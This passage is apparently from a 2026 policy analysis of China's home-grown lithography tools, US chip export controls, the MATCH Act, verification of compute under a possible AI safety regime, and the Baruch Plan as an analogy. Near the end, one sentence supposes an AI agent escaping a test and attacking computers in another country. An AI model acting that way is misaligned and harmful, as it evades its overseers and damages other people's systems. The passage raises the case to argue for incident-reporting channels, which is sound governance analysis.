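The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story from July, reports that a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, is building immersion DUV machines in series for the first time. The state-owned company, founded in 2023, has absorbed teams from two lithography firms, Huawei-linked Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

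The news outlet The Information, which broke the story on July 27, cited two people who expected deliveries during 2026. Three days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five machines had already been delivered and were being tested. Either way, the program is at its first deliveries. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that chipmakers care about yield, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, and nobody has published those figures for the Chinese machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour and align successive layers to within 2.5 nm.

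ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026, so five machines is less than 4 percent of its output. It also plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That would add 39 machines a year, nearly twice Aishengna's target for 2027.

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. If Aishengna built 25 by the end of 2027 and then 20 a year, it would not match those imports until late 2035, even if its machines were as productive as the Dutch ones. Aishengna may build faster, but late parts from suppliers have already limited its output for 2026.

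Some of those parts come from Japan, and the optics may be German. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the machine Yuliangsheng helped develop uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. SMIC and Huawei are testing the machine. Huawei is also investing in lithography equipment suppliers and helping them get their machines into fabs. A supply chain that uses Japanese parts and German lenses still depends on US allies, whose governments could slow it down. The lenses also suggest that components get past export controls, as chips do.

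### A forecast from ASML's own history

The AI Futures Project published its forecast in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. The project predicts when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, because vaguer milestones can mislead. ASML's EUV machines, for example, could have counted as "pre-commercial" from 2006 until 2019. The analyst Dylan Patel's prediction that China will have pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030 could therefore come true many years before China mass-produces chips with them.

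The forecast makes two estimates for China, based on how long the whole industry took to reach commercial 7 nm production with immersion DUV, which TSMC began in 2018. The first counts 30 years from the first DUV machine for research, in 1988, and adds them to 2002, when SMEE was founded, which gives 2032. The second counts 27 years from ASML's first DUV product, in 1991, and adds them to 2011, the year of SMEE's first comparable machine, which gives 2038.

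The other method matches China's best machine, Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype, with an old ASML model. The forecasters put the prototype level with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to produce a model capable of 7 nm, and TSMC was using immersion machines for commercial 7 nm production after eleven years. If China took as long, it would have a machine capable of 7 nm in 2033 and be using such machines for commercial production in 2036.

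| Milestone | From the industry's history | From matching machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV machines in large-scale 7 nm production | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Chinese EUV machines in large-scale 5 nm production | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The July reports move this forecast only one year earlier. ASML shipped a machine like the Chinese one in about 2009, so if China reached that point in 2026, the same gaps lead to 2032–2035. ChinaTechNews presented the reports as an embarrassment for the forecast, but the forecasters already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027. In September, François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at the bank UBS, wrote that Chinese toolmakers seemed to be where ASML was in 2004, as Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reports. With 2004 as the matching year, the method gives 2037–2040, so the choice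 of year affects the forecast more than the five machines do.

A bigger weakness is that both methods rely on one company's history and assume that China will move at the same pace. If China went twice as fast from its 2025 prototypes, the second method would give 2029–2031 for DUV and 2031–2032 for EUV. There are good reasons to expect China to move somewhat faster than that company did. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, can take imported machines apart, and have hired people from ASML. The state will also pay for work that no commercial supplier would fund. The forecasters expect increasingly capable AI to help with software, simulation and experiments too, and they call the size of that effect a large source of uncertainty.

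Other factors could slow China down. ASML relied on suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, and developed its machines alongside the best fabs. Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive chemicals that DUV printing needs. Knowing ASML's design helps most in building a prototype and much less in getting thousands of parts to work together every day. The mid-2030s therefore still seem a sensible central guess for DUV, close to Ansari's dates of 2032 and 2036 for when regulators lose the advantage that concentration gives them.

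### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed that China also has a prototype EUV machine. A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in Shenzhen in early 2025, partly with components from old ASML machines. The prototype, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters described it. According to an August 2026 review by Tom's Hardware, it still had not exposed a wafer.

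The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Neither date refers to mass production. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and had a commercial product about 18 years later.

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source made from parts that it says are 90 percent Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source is still three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts. A wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so at 15 watts each exposure takes about 40 times as long, all else being equal. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different design.

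Chinese engineers have struggled even more with the mirrors. EUV light does not pass through glass, so the machine uses a series of mirrors to direct it, and each mirror absorbs some of the light. If each of eleven reflections preserves 70 percent of the light, about 2 percent reaches the wafer (0.7¹¹). At 65 percent, less than 0.9 percent does, which cuts the machine's output by more than half even with an equally good light source.

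*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China will have a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks Beijing may publicize prototypes partly to persuade the United States that restrictions are pointless. Local officials and companies also have reasons to exaggerate. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes how they use announcements to compete for money and attention from the central government. Reports of the Shenzhen machine are a little more credible than most of these claims because China tried to keep the machine secret.

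### Plans before the controls, customers after them

China wanted its own lithography machines long before the United States restricted chips, and it would still have wanted them without the restrictions. A state research program hired SMEE to build a DUV machine in 2002, the government started another push in 2008, and its Made in China 2025 plan made EUV a goal in 2015.

The early programs achieved little, though. SMEE earned about $50 million from one DUV model before dropping it for lack of interest, and it has sold hardly any of the 90 nm machines it first built in 2011. Chinese chipmakers could buy better equipment from ASML. Toolmakers also need test data from fabs to improve their machines, but one Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine.

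The controls increased demand for Chinese-made equipment. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and began supporting Chinese equipment makers. SiCarrier was founded in 2021 and its subsidiary Yuliangsheng in 2022, though Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. Chinese suppliers' share of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought rose from about 10 percent to 35 percent in the three years to 2025, according to industry association figures that Tom's Hardware cites. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, took in more than four times as much revenue in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2020.

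Chinese suppliers' gains are uneven. They have more than 40 percent of domestic sales of etching and thin-film deposition tools, but only 18 percent in lithography, where they mostly sell older types of machine and tools for packaging. New customers helped most where Chinese tools were already nearly good enough.

The Chinese government was also promoting domestic equipment, which makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate. It had set a target of 30 percent domestic equipment for 2025, and since the end of that year, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. The government had wanted self-sufficiency since 2002 and might have imposed such a rule anyway, but it waited two decades and acted only after foreign supply had become unreliable.

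The same controls slowed production. People familiar with the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the restrictions had held back China's progress for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. They may be making excuses for missed targets, but their account is consistent with how slowly SMIC has moved beyond 7 nm. So the controls have probably meant that China will complete its own supply chain sooner but make fewer chips until then.

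A US ban on selling AI chips to China should do more to speed up a rival producer than a ban on selling chipmaking machines, which should do more to delay one. The chip ban gives Huawei customers without making its chips any harder to produce. The machine ban gives Chinese toolmakers customers too, but it leaves SMIC short of equipment in the meantime. The MATCH Act would go further and stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese fabs already own. That would hurt production soon and leave those fabs little choice but to help domestic toolmakers.

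### What happened to firms that lost American goods

Several economists have measured how Chinese firms respond to export controls, mostly using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected one. If affected firms went from 10 patents to 18 while unaffected firms went from 10 to 14, the estimated effect of the controls would be four extra patents.

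The study most favorable to critics of controls is *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which examines an earlier US rule, from 2007, on civilian goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but the Bureau of Industry and Security removed 18 of them after a review. The study uses this change to compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with firms that had imported only the 18 removed ones, following both groups from 2001 to 2013.

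Affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and purchases elsewhere did not make up the loss. Relative to the comparison group, the firms' research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Related patent applications by domestic suppliers of the controlled goods rose by 361 percent, from a low base. Liu and colleagues conclude that controls can erode the leverage of the state that imposes them.

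The direction of this result is believable, but its size may not carry over to chips. The Bureau did not choose the 18 products at random; it spared those with less military value or more suppliers elsewhere. Electrical machinery was the largest category among the controlled goods but not among the spared ones, so a Chinese program that favored electronics after 2007 could have produced some of the difference. Patents are also a poor measure of progress toward a machine as complicated as ASML's.

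Other studies look at the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist of named firms. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared the accounts of listed and unlisted Chinese firms between 2012 and 2024, allowing for the different dates on which firms were listed. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but it had no significant effect on solvency, so most firms shrank without failing. Albertson and colleagues could not tell whether listed firms had moved business to new, unlisted companies, in which case these figures would overstate the decline.

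The evidence is mixed on whether blacklisting makes firms innovate more. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on the mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and finds that blacklisting raised their patent applications and research spending. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matches blacklisted firms with similar non-blacklisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and finds no increase in research spending. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper (Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, 2024), finds that blacklisted firms produced fewer and weaker patents, though firms that already had many patents suffered less.

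The disagreement may come partly from the choice of comparison group. Blacklisting a firm also alarms its competitors, who may start replacing American parts in case they are listed next. If listed and unlisted firms both raise research spending by 20 percent, a study that compares them will find no effect. Blacklisting also gives a firm a reason to innovate while taking away revenue that would pay for it.

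For a global regime, the effect of restrictions on the average firm matters less than their effect on the few firms that could complete a separate supply chain. Huawei lost its foreign supplier, TSMC, but had state support and the money to fund replacements. The finding that strong innovators suffer least fits Huawei's case, but no statistical study can show when its partners would have built a DUV machine if TSMC had kept supplying Huawei.

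### Chips that Beijing does not want to buy

China has also restricted foreign chips. In September 2025 it barred technology companies from buying Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to have, as CSIS notes. According to press reports that November, the government told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang was arguing against the export controls, and the figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Both governments contributed to the drop. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer, and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying it.

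These limits weaken the argument that selling more American chips would stop China from building its own supply chain. Beijing can reserve a market for Huawei by decree, whatever Nvidia offers. The limits also weaken conditional supply, because a government that turns down chips will not accept inspections to get them.

Chinese users seem less determined than their government to replace Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. C4ADS found that universities and research institutes were still obtaining restricted Nvidia chips until January 2026, months after the ban on purchases, and smugglers would have no customers if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. Access to better chips therefore still has some value in a negotiation, though less than when Nvidia had 95 percent of the market. That value will keep falling as Chinese chips improve.

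### A regime with two producers

A second supply chain would make it harder, but still possible, for a safety regime to count new chips. Conditional supply of chips would work only if both producers took part. The regime would have to penalize a producer by some means other than withholding chips.

Inspectors would have to count chips in Chinese fabs as well as in Taiwan and Arizona. They could compare a fab's declared output with the most its machines could print. A plant with ten immersion lithography machines, each making 150 exposures an hour for 7,000 hours a year, would make 10.5 million exposures. If each wafer needs 70 exposures and yields 20 working AI chips, the plant can make at most 150,000 wafers and 3 million chips. If it declared 2 million, inspectors could ask about the unexplained third of its capacity, though the explanation might be innocent, such as idle machines, bad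 wafers or phone chips.

Multipatterning makes this check easier because a fab that needs more exposures per chip also needs more machines and a larger building. But Chinese secrecy is an obstacle. Engineers on the Shenzhen project worked under false names, and Reuters reported on the machine nearly a year after it was completed. Aishengna has no website. An agreement would have to open such sites to foreigners, including engineers from the companies that China is trying to replace.

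For conditional supply, consider a third country that wants 100,000 AI chips a year and breaks the safety rules:

| Producers | Who stops selling | Chips the country can still buy each year |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only producer | 0 |
| Two, of which the second can spare 10,000 chips | The first alone | 10,000 |
| Two, of which the second can spare 80,000 chips | The first alone | 80,000 |
| Two, of any size | Both | 0 |

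China is nearer to the second row than the third, since Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, but 10,000 chips would be more than enough to violate a strict compute threshold. As Chinese output grows, an American refusal to sell will give a Chinese company an opportunity. In the last row, the full penalty returns, but each producer has to turn away a customer that the other could secretly supply. Export records and checks on chip locations would let each producer see whether the other was doing so.

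A separate Chinese supply chain would matter most when China itself broke the rules. Today the United States can threaten to withhold chips without limiting its own developers. If China had enough chips of its own, the United States would have to offer something else, most obviously limits on its own developers. If one side then broke the agreement, the other would stop observing it too.

Whether that threat is enough to deter cheating depends on how long the cheating stays hidden. Suppose each year of mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each side, a year of open racing 1 point, and a year of successful cheating 5 points to the cheater. Over ten years, keeping the agreement earns each side 30 points. If the cheating is discovered after *k* years and both sides race from then on, the cheater earns 5*k* + (10 − *k*), or 10 + 4*k*. That is only 14 points if discovery takes one year, and it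 exceeds 30 only if the cheating stays hidden for more than five years.

An AI safety agreement requires both governments to prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each to be able to detect cheating soon enough. It does not require a monopoly on chips. Two chip-producing countries are well placed to detect each other's cheating, because each has people who know how a fab works and a strong reason to scrutinize the other's fabs. The Soviet Union's support for nuclear export rules shows that a rival supplier can also have its own reasons to keep a technology from spreading.

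The result changes if a short head start could be decisive. If one year of secret work were worth 25 points, a cheater caught after that year would still finish with 34 points, more than the 30 for honesty. Inspectors would then have to find a hidden cluster before its owner finished assembling it. A sole supplier has an advantage here because it can keep the cheater from getting the chips.

Timing also affects what each government would accept. Because Chinese production is growing, the United States has a reason to bargain early, while China has a reason to wait for better terms unless it fears what American developers will build in the meantime. Inspections under an early agreement would also be very unequal. American inspectors would need access to a few fabs run by SMIC and Huawei, while Chinese inspectors would need access to the plants that make nearly all the world's AI chips, most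 of which are in Taiwan.

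## Whether the controlling state will accept limits on itself

US export controls limit what other countries can do with AI chips, but most of the world's AI computing power belongs to American companies. A safety regime that exempted the United States would miss most of the hardware that could train a dangerous model. Other governments could not easily force the United States to join, because the obvious penalty is withholding chips, and American companies design most of them. The United States would have to join voluntarily, and its chip policy since January 2025 gives some idea of how likely that is.

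### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before it left office in January 2025. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal.

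Every other country was in the middle tier, which put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. Each could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027. A company there could apply for a separate allowance, rising to about 320,000 by the end of 2027, if it met strict security standards and showed that it was cutting its supply ties with China.

Companies from the top tier could get a general authorization to build data centers in middle-tier countries if they met 19 requirements. These covered reporting installed chips, vetting staff, disposing of old hardware and protecting model weights (the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned). The companies also had to notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one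 middle-tier country.

Of all the recent US chip rules, this one came closest to making access depend on safety. It required developers to guard their model weights and report large training runs, as a safety regime would. But according to CSIS, these requirements were mainly meant to prevent a subsidiary abroad from training a powerful model and passing the weights to China. The rule did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or to stop a training run that looked unsafe.

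The caps were meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10²⁶ operations, so they were not really safety limits either. A country that put its whole allowance of 49,901 H100-equivalents into one cluster would reach that level in about 23 days if the chips ran at half their peak 8-bit speed, as assumed earlier for hidden clusters, or in about two months at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. American companies could train models of any size at home, and a week after the rule came out, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had required them to report their largest runs.

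### From caps to a 25 percent charge

The Trump administration scrapped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply. The administration had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April but reversed that decision in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they sold to China under the new licences.

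The Bureau of Industry and Security went further on January 13, 2026, when it stopped routinely refusing licences to sell the H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Exporters had to certify that their sales would not delay American orders, and that shipments to China would stay below half of equivalent shipments to US users. They also had to identify the final users and prevent unauthorized remote access. The chips had to travel from Taiwan through a testing laboratory in the United States, which allowed the US government to collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

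These terms would have let China buy nearly a million H200s, according to researchers cited by the Institute for Security and Technology. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory, so these sales could have nearly doubled the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025.

Actual sales were much smaller. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped. At $25,000 each, roughly the price CSIS assumes for an H100, that would be 96,000 chips. The real number was probably lower because an H200 costs more. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

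By then US policy was tightening again, with the November rule on remote access and five transit countries, and the bill in Congress to ban Blackwell sales to China. Through all these changes, the US government asked for several things in return for chips:

| Policy | Dates | What the US government asked for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January to May 2025 | Security for chips and model weights, reports of advanced training, fewer ties to China |
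| H20 licences | From July 2025 | 15 percent of revenue |
| H200 licences | From January 2026 | A 25 percent tariff, customer checks, priority for American buyers |
| Remote access rule | From November 2026 | A licence before supplying data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

None of these policies made access to chips depend on how safely the buyer developed AI. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Swiss company with excellent safety testing faced the same national cap as one with none. A Chinese developer could later qualify for H200s without testing its models or reporting accidents. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would have made access depend on safety in both cases. Buyers had good reason to conclude that political alignment and money, rather than safety work, would get them chips.

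### Buyers who negotiated

The Gulf states benefited from this approach. The Diffusion Rule had placed Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in its middle tier, though CSIS thought the Emirates would welcome the rule's clarity, since companies there had previously needed a licence for any purchase. After the rule was withdrawn, both governments bargained directly with Washington and promised large investments in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 130,000 H100s, well over twice the old cap for a whole country.

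The approvals came with security and reporting requirements, so they were a form of leverage. But a government that got chips through a private deal will expect another private deal when asked to accept common safety rules. Poorer countries have less to offer and may resent the difference.

Malaysia fared worse. CSIS expected the Diffusion Rule to hurt it more than any other country, because its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. The rule was dropped, but in November 2026 the Bureau named Malaysia as one of five diversion risks. A Malaysian official planning for the next decade could reasonably want some capacity that does not depend on American permission. CSIS had warned that middle-tier countries might respond by jointly building modest AI technology of their own that was good enough for most purposes.

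According to reports cited by the Institute for Security and Technology, China also set conditions, approving some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer bought Chinese ones as well, in a ratio described as "70:30". The institute adds that each new layer of monitoring can give a country another reason to rely on its own hardware. That applies to safety monitoring too, although a buyer might tolerate it better if the seller accepted the same monitoring at home.

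### The MATCH Act and its 150-day deadline

The US government depends on its allies most for chipmaking machines. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to end that difference.

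Under the bill described in *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the Commerce and State Departments would first list the chipmaking machines that China and other "countries of concern" cannot produce in volume at comparable quality, and the fabs in those countries that make advanced chips. They would then press allied governments to restrict sales and servicing to match American rules. If an ally had not done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department would apply US controls to that ally's machines. It could lift those controls once the ally adopted equivalent rules.

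The House committee's version gives allies 240 days, but Faisal reports that the version congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defense bill gives them 150. If the bill became law on December 31, 2026, the shorter deadline would fall on May 30, 2027. Negotiators also softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

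The House version would apply US export rules to any listed foreign machine that contains controlled American parts. Normally, such parts bring a foreign product under the rules only if they exceed 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations. A $100 million Dutch machine with $1 million of controlled American parts would be far below the normal threshold, but the bill would cover it. The bill would also let the US government remove the exemption that Dutch and Japanese exporters have had since December 2024.

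The *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, states in its findings that the government "should work closely with allies and partners" to align controls. The Dutch government nevertheless told POLITICO that measures reaching across borders were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes the EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

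Part of the resistance is financial. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about a fifth in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, but Chinese toolmakers did gain customers after earlier restrictions.

Cooperating with the United States has also hurt its allies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes how US pressure in 2025 contributed to the Dutch government's decision to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. The dispute began with an American rule, and the Netherlands had little to gain from it.

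Japan has been quieter. Since July 2023 it has required licences to export advanced lithography machines to any country, which avoids naming China, and it added more chipmaking tools in May 2025. Both Japan and the Netherlands introduced national controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, so CSIS seems to overstate its case when it claims that their governments cannot control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with military uses. But both do prefer rules that several countries have agreed on.

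Taiwan has cooperated against Chinese chipmakers while protecting its own position. It added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025, but that autumn it rejected a US proposal to move enough chip production to the United States to meet half of US demand. Chatham House argues that changes in US policy make it hard for Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands to plan. For example, the US administration was licensing H200 sales to China for a fee in the same months that Congress was demanding that allies give up sales of chipmaking machines.

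The United States could probably force ASML to comply, since the light sources in its EUV machines come from San Diego. But compelling a company to cancel a sale is much easier than running a safety regime against its government's wishes. Inspectors would need access to the factory in Veldhoven and to Dutch export records, and they would need Dutch police to investigate missing parts. Šefčovič's offer suggests that Europeans object mainly to having no say in the rules. If so, they might help more with a jointly written agreement than with the MATCH Act.

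IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on December 8 that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027. Any bill that this Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

### What the Baruch Plan offered

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to put nuclear technology under international control. Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. A new international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs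 and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a convention against atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of it taking effect. They would work out a system of control afterwards, and the veto would remain.

Both sides had understandable reasons for rejecting the other's sequence. Baruch's sequence required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States kept its bombs for a transition of unknown length. Even after the transition, American scientists would know how to make more. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one.

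American conduct during the talks did not help. The US military tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and in August Truman signed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. The Commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

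The plan might have failed whatever the order of concessions. Stalin had started a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he might have rejected any agreement that stopped it. The episode is better evidence of how hard it is for a leading state to make a credible offer than of what a different offer would have achieved.

The same disagreement about order could arise over AI. An American government might want Chinese data centers open to inspectors before it relaxed any chip controls or slowed its own developers, while China might want the chips or the slowdown first. Amodei's proposal to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China is closer to Baruch's order than to Gromyko's.

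Breaking the exchange into small steps could help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 30 points from a completed agreement, but would lose 100 if it made all its concessions at once and the other side then backed out. It should go first only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 23 percent (30 ÷ 130). If it can make its concessions in ten equal steps and wait for a response after each, it risks only 10 points on the first step, and can go first if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 75 percent (30 ÷ 40). This assumes that a dishonest partner would back out at the first opportunity, but a more patient one might cooperate for nine steps and cheat on the last.

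### Where chips differ from bombs

Concessions on chips are easier to make in small steps than concessions on the atomic bomb were. The United States could license 10,000 chips after China opened one data center to inspectors, then 20,000 after the next, and stop if inspectors were turned away. A developer that had slowed down could also speed up again within days. In 1946, much of what the United States had to offer was knowledge, which it could not take back once shared.

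In other ways, a deal on AI would require more of the United States. The US government owned all the bombs in 1946 and controlled the plants that made material for them, so giving them up would have cost American companies very little. Private companies own most AI chips, have spent enormous sums on them, and use the same chips to serve customers. Limits on training would affect their revenue and share prices, and they would lobby against limits they disliked.

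China also has much more to bargain with than the Soviet Union had in 1946. It has its own advanced AI developers and chipmakers, and access to perhaps 14 percent of the world's AI computing power. That makes it harder to pressure, but it also gives the United States a reason to negotiate, since an agreement would limit a rival that is already close behind. The United States might also need other governments' consent to make an offer. Baruch proposed international control of uranium plants in Tennessee, but a similar proposal for chips would involve factories in Taiwan and in Veldhoven, the Netherlands.

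The US government has made no comparable offer for AI. In February 2026 it sent a delegation to an AI summit in India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke there about "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". That is a clear statement against the kind of regime that Belfield and others propose, though it came before a summer of alarming incidents involving AI agents.

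### Self-policing at home

The US government's first response was a voluntary framework for reviewing companies' most advanced AI systems, which resulted from an executive order of June 2, 2026. The administration kept the framework confidential, and in September a group of advocacy organizations asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A confidential review may still catch dangerous models, but it cannot reassure foreign governments that don't know what the reviewers look for.

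On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that this monitoring works, and independent board members should oversee the results.

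These are sensible practices, and the outside audits could expose problems that a company would prefer to ignore. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On December 3 the White House added deadlines. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027.

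In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the AI companies went further and urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would slow down their own employers, so the letter is a better sign of willingness to accept limits than similar requests from outsiders. But the government has not agreed to the request.

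### What Beijing could check

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 10²⁷ operations and its own tests suggest that the model could be dangerous. Under the accord, the auditor would tell the board, and the board ought to act. If the company went ahead anyway, it would have broken a promise but no law, and the Chinese government might never hear about it.

A domestic law could let a US agency stop the run and fine the company. California took a small step in September 2025 with a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though it sets no limit on training. Amodei's proposed federal legislation would go further and let the government block risky training. Such a law would protect people everywhere if the agency enforced it well. But Beijing would have to trust an American agency to enforce it against American companies during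 a race with China, and Congress could repeal it.

Mutual verification would let China, or inspectors both sides trusted, check what an American cluster was doing. They might locate it through a shared registry, detect a large run from its power use and network traffic, and ask for evidence of what the chips were doing. American inspectors would have the same rights in China. Of the three arrangements, only this one would let each government slow down without relying on the other's word.

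Domestic rules could still make international inspection easier to set up. If US auditors recorded training runs and chip locations in a standard format, the government could later share those records with an international inspectorate. A country that already inspects its own companies also gives up less when it admits foreign inspectors. The accord's minimum standards could be a first step, but only if someone outside the six companies can see the results.

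Talks between the United States and China are so far still a long way from any agreement on inspections. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he did not describe any. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government included that agreement in its written statements.

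The incident channel is the most useful of these results. If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Using the channel honestly would also give each government some practice in admitting failures to its rival. But each side decides what to report, and neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect a data center.

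## Whether limiting chips will still limit dangerous AI

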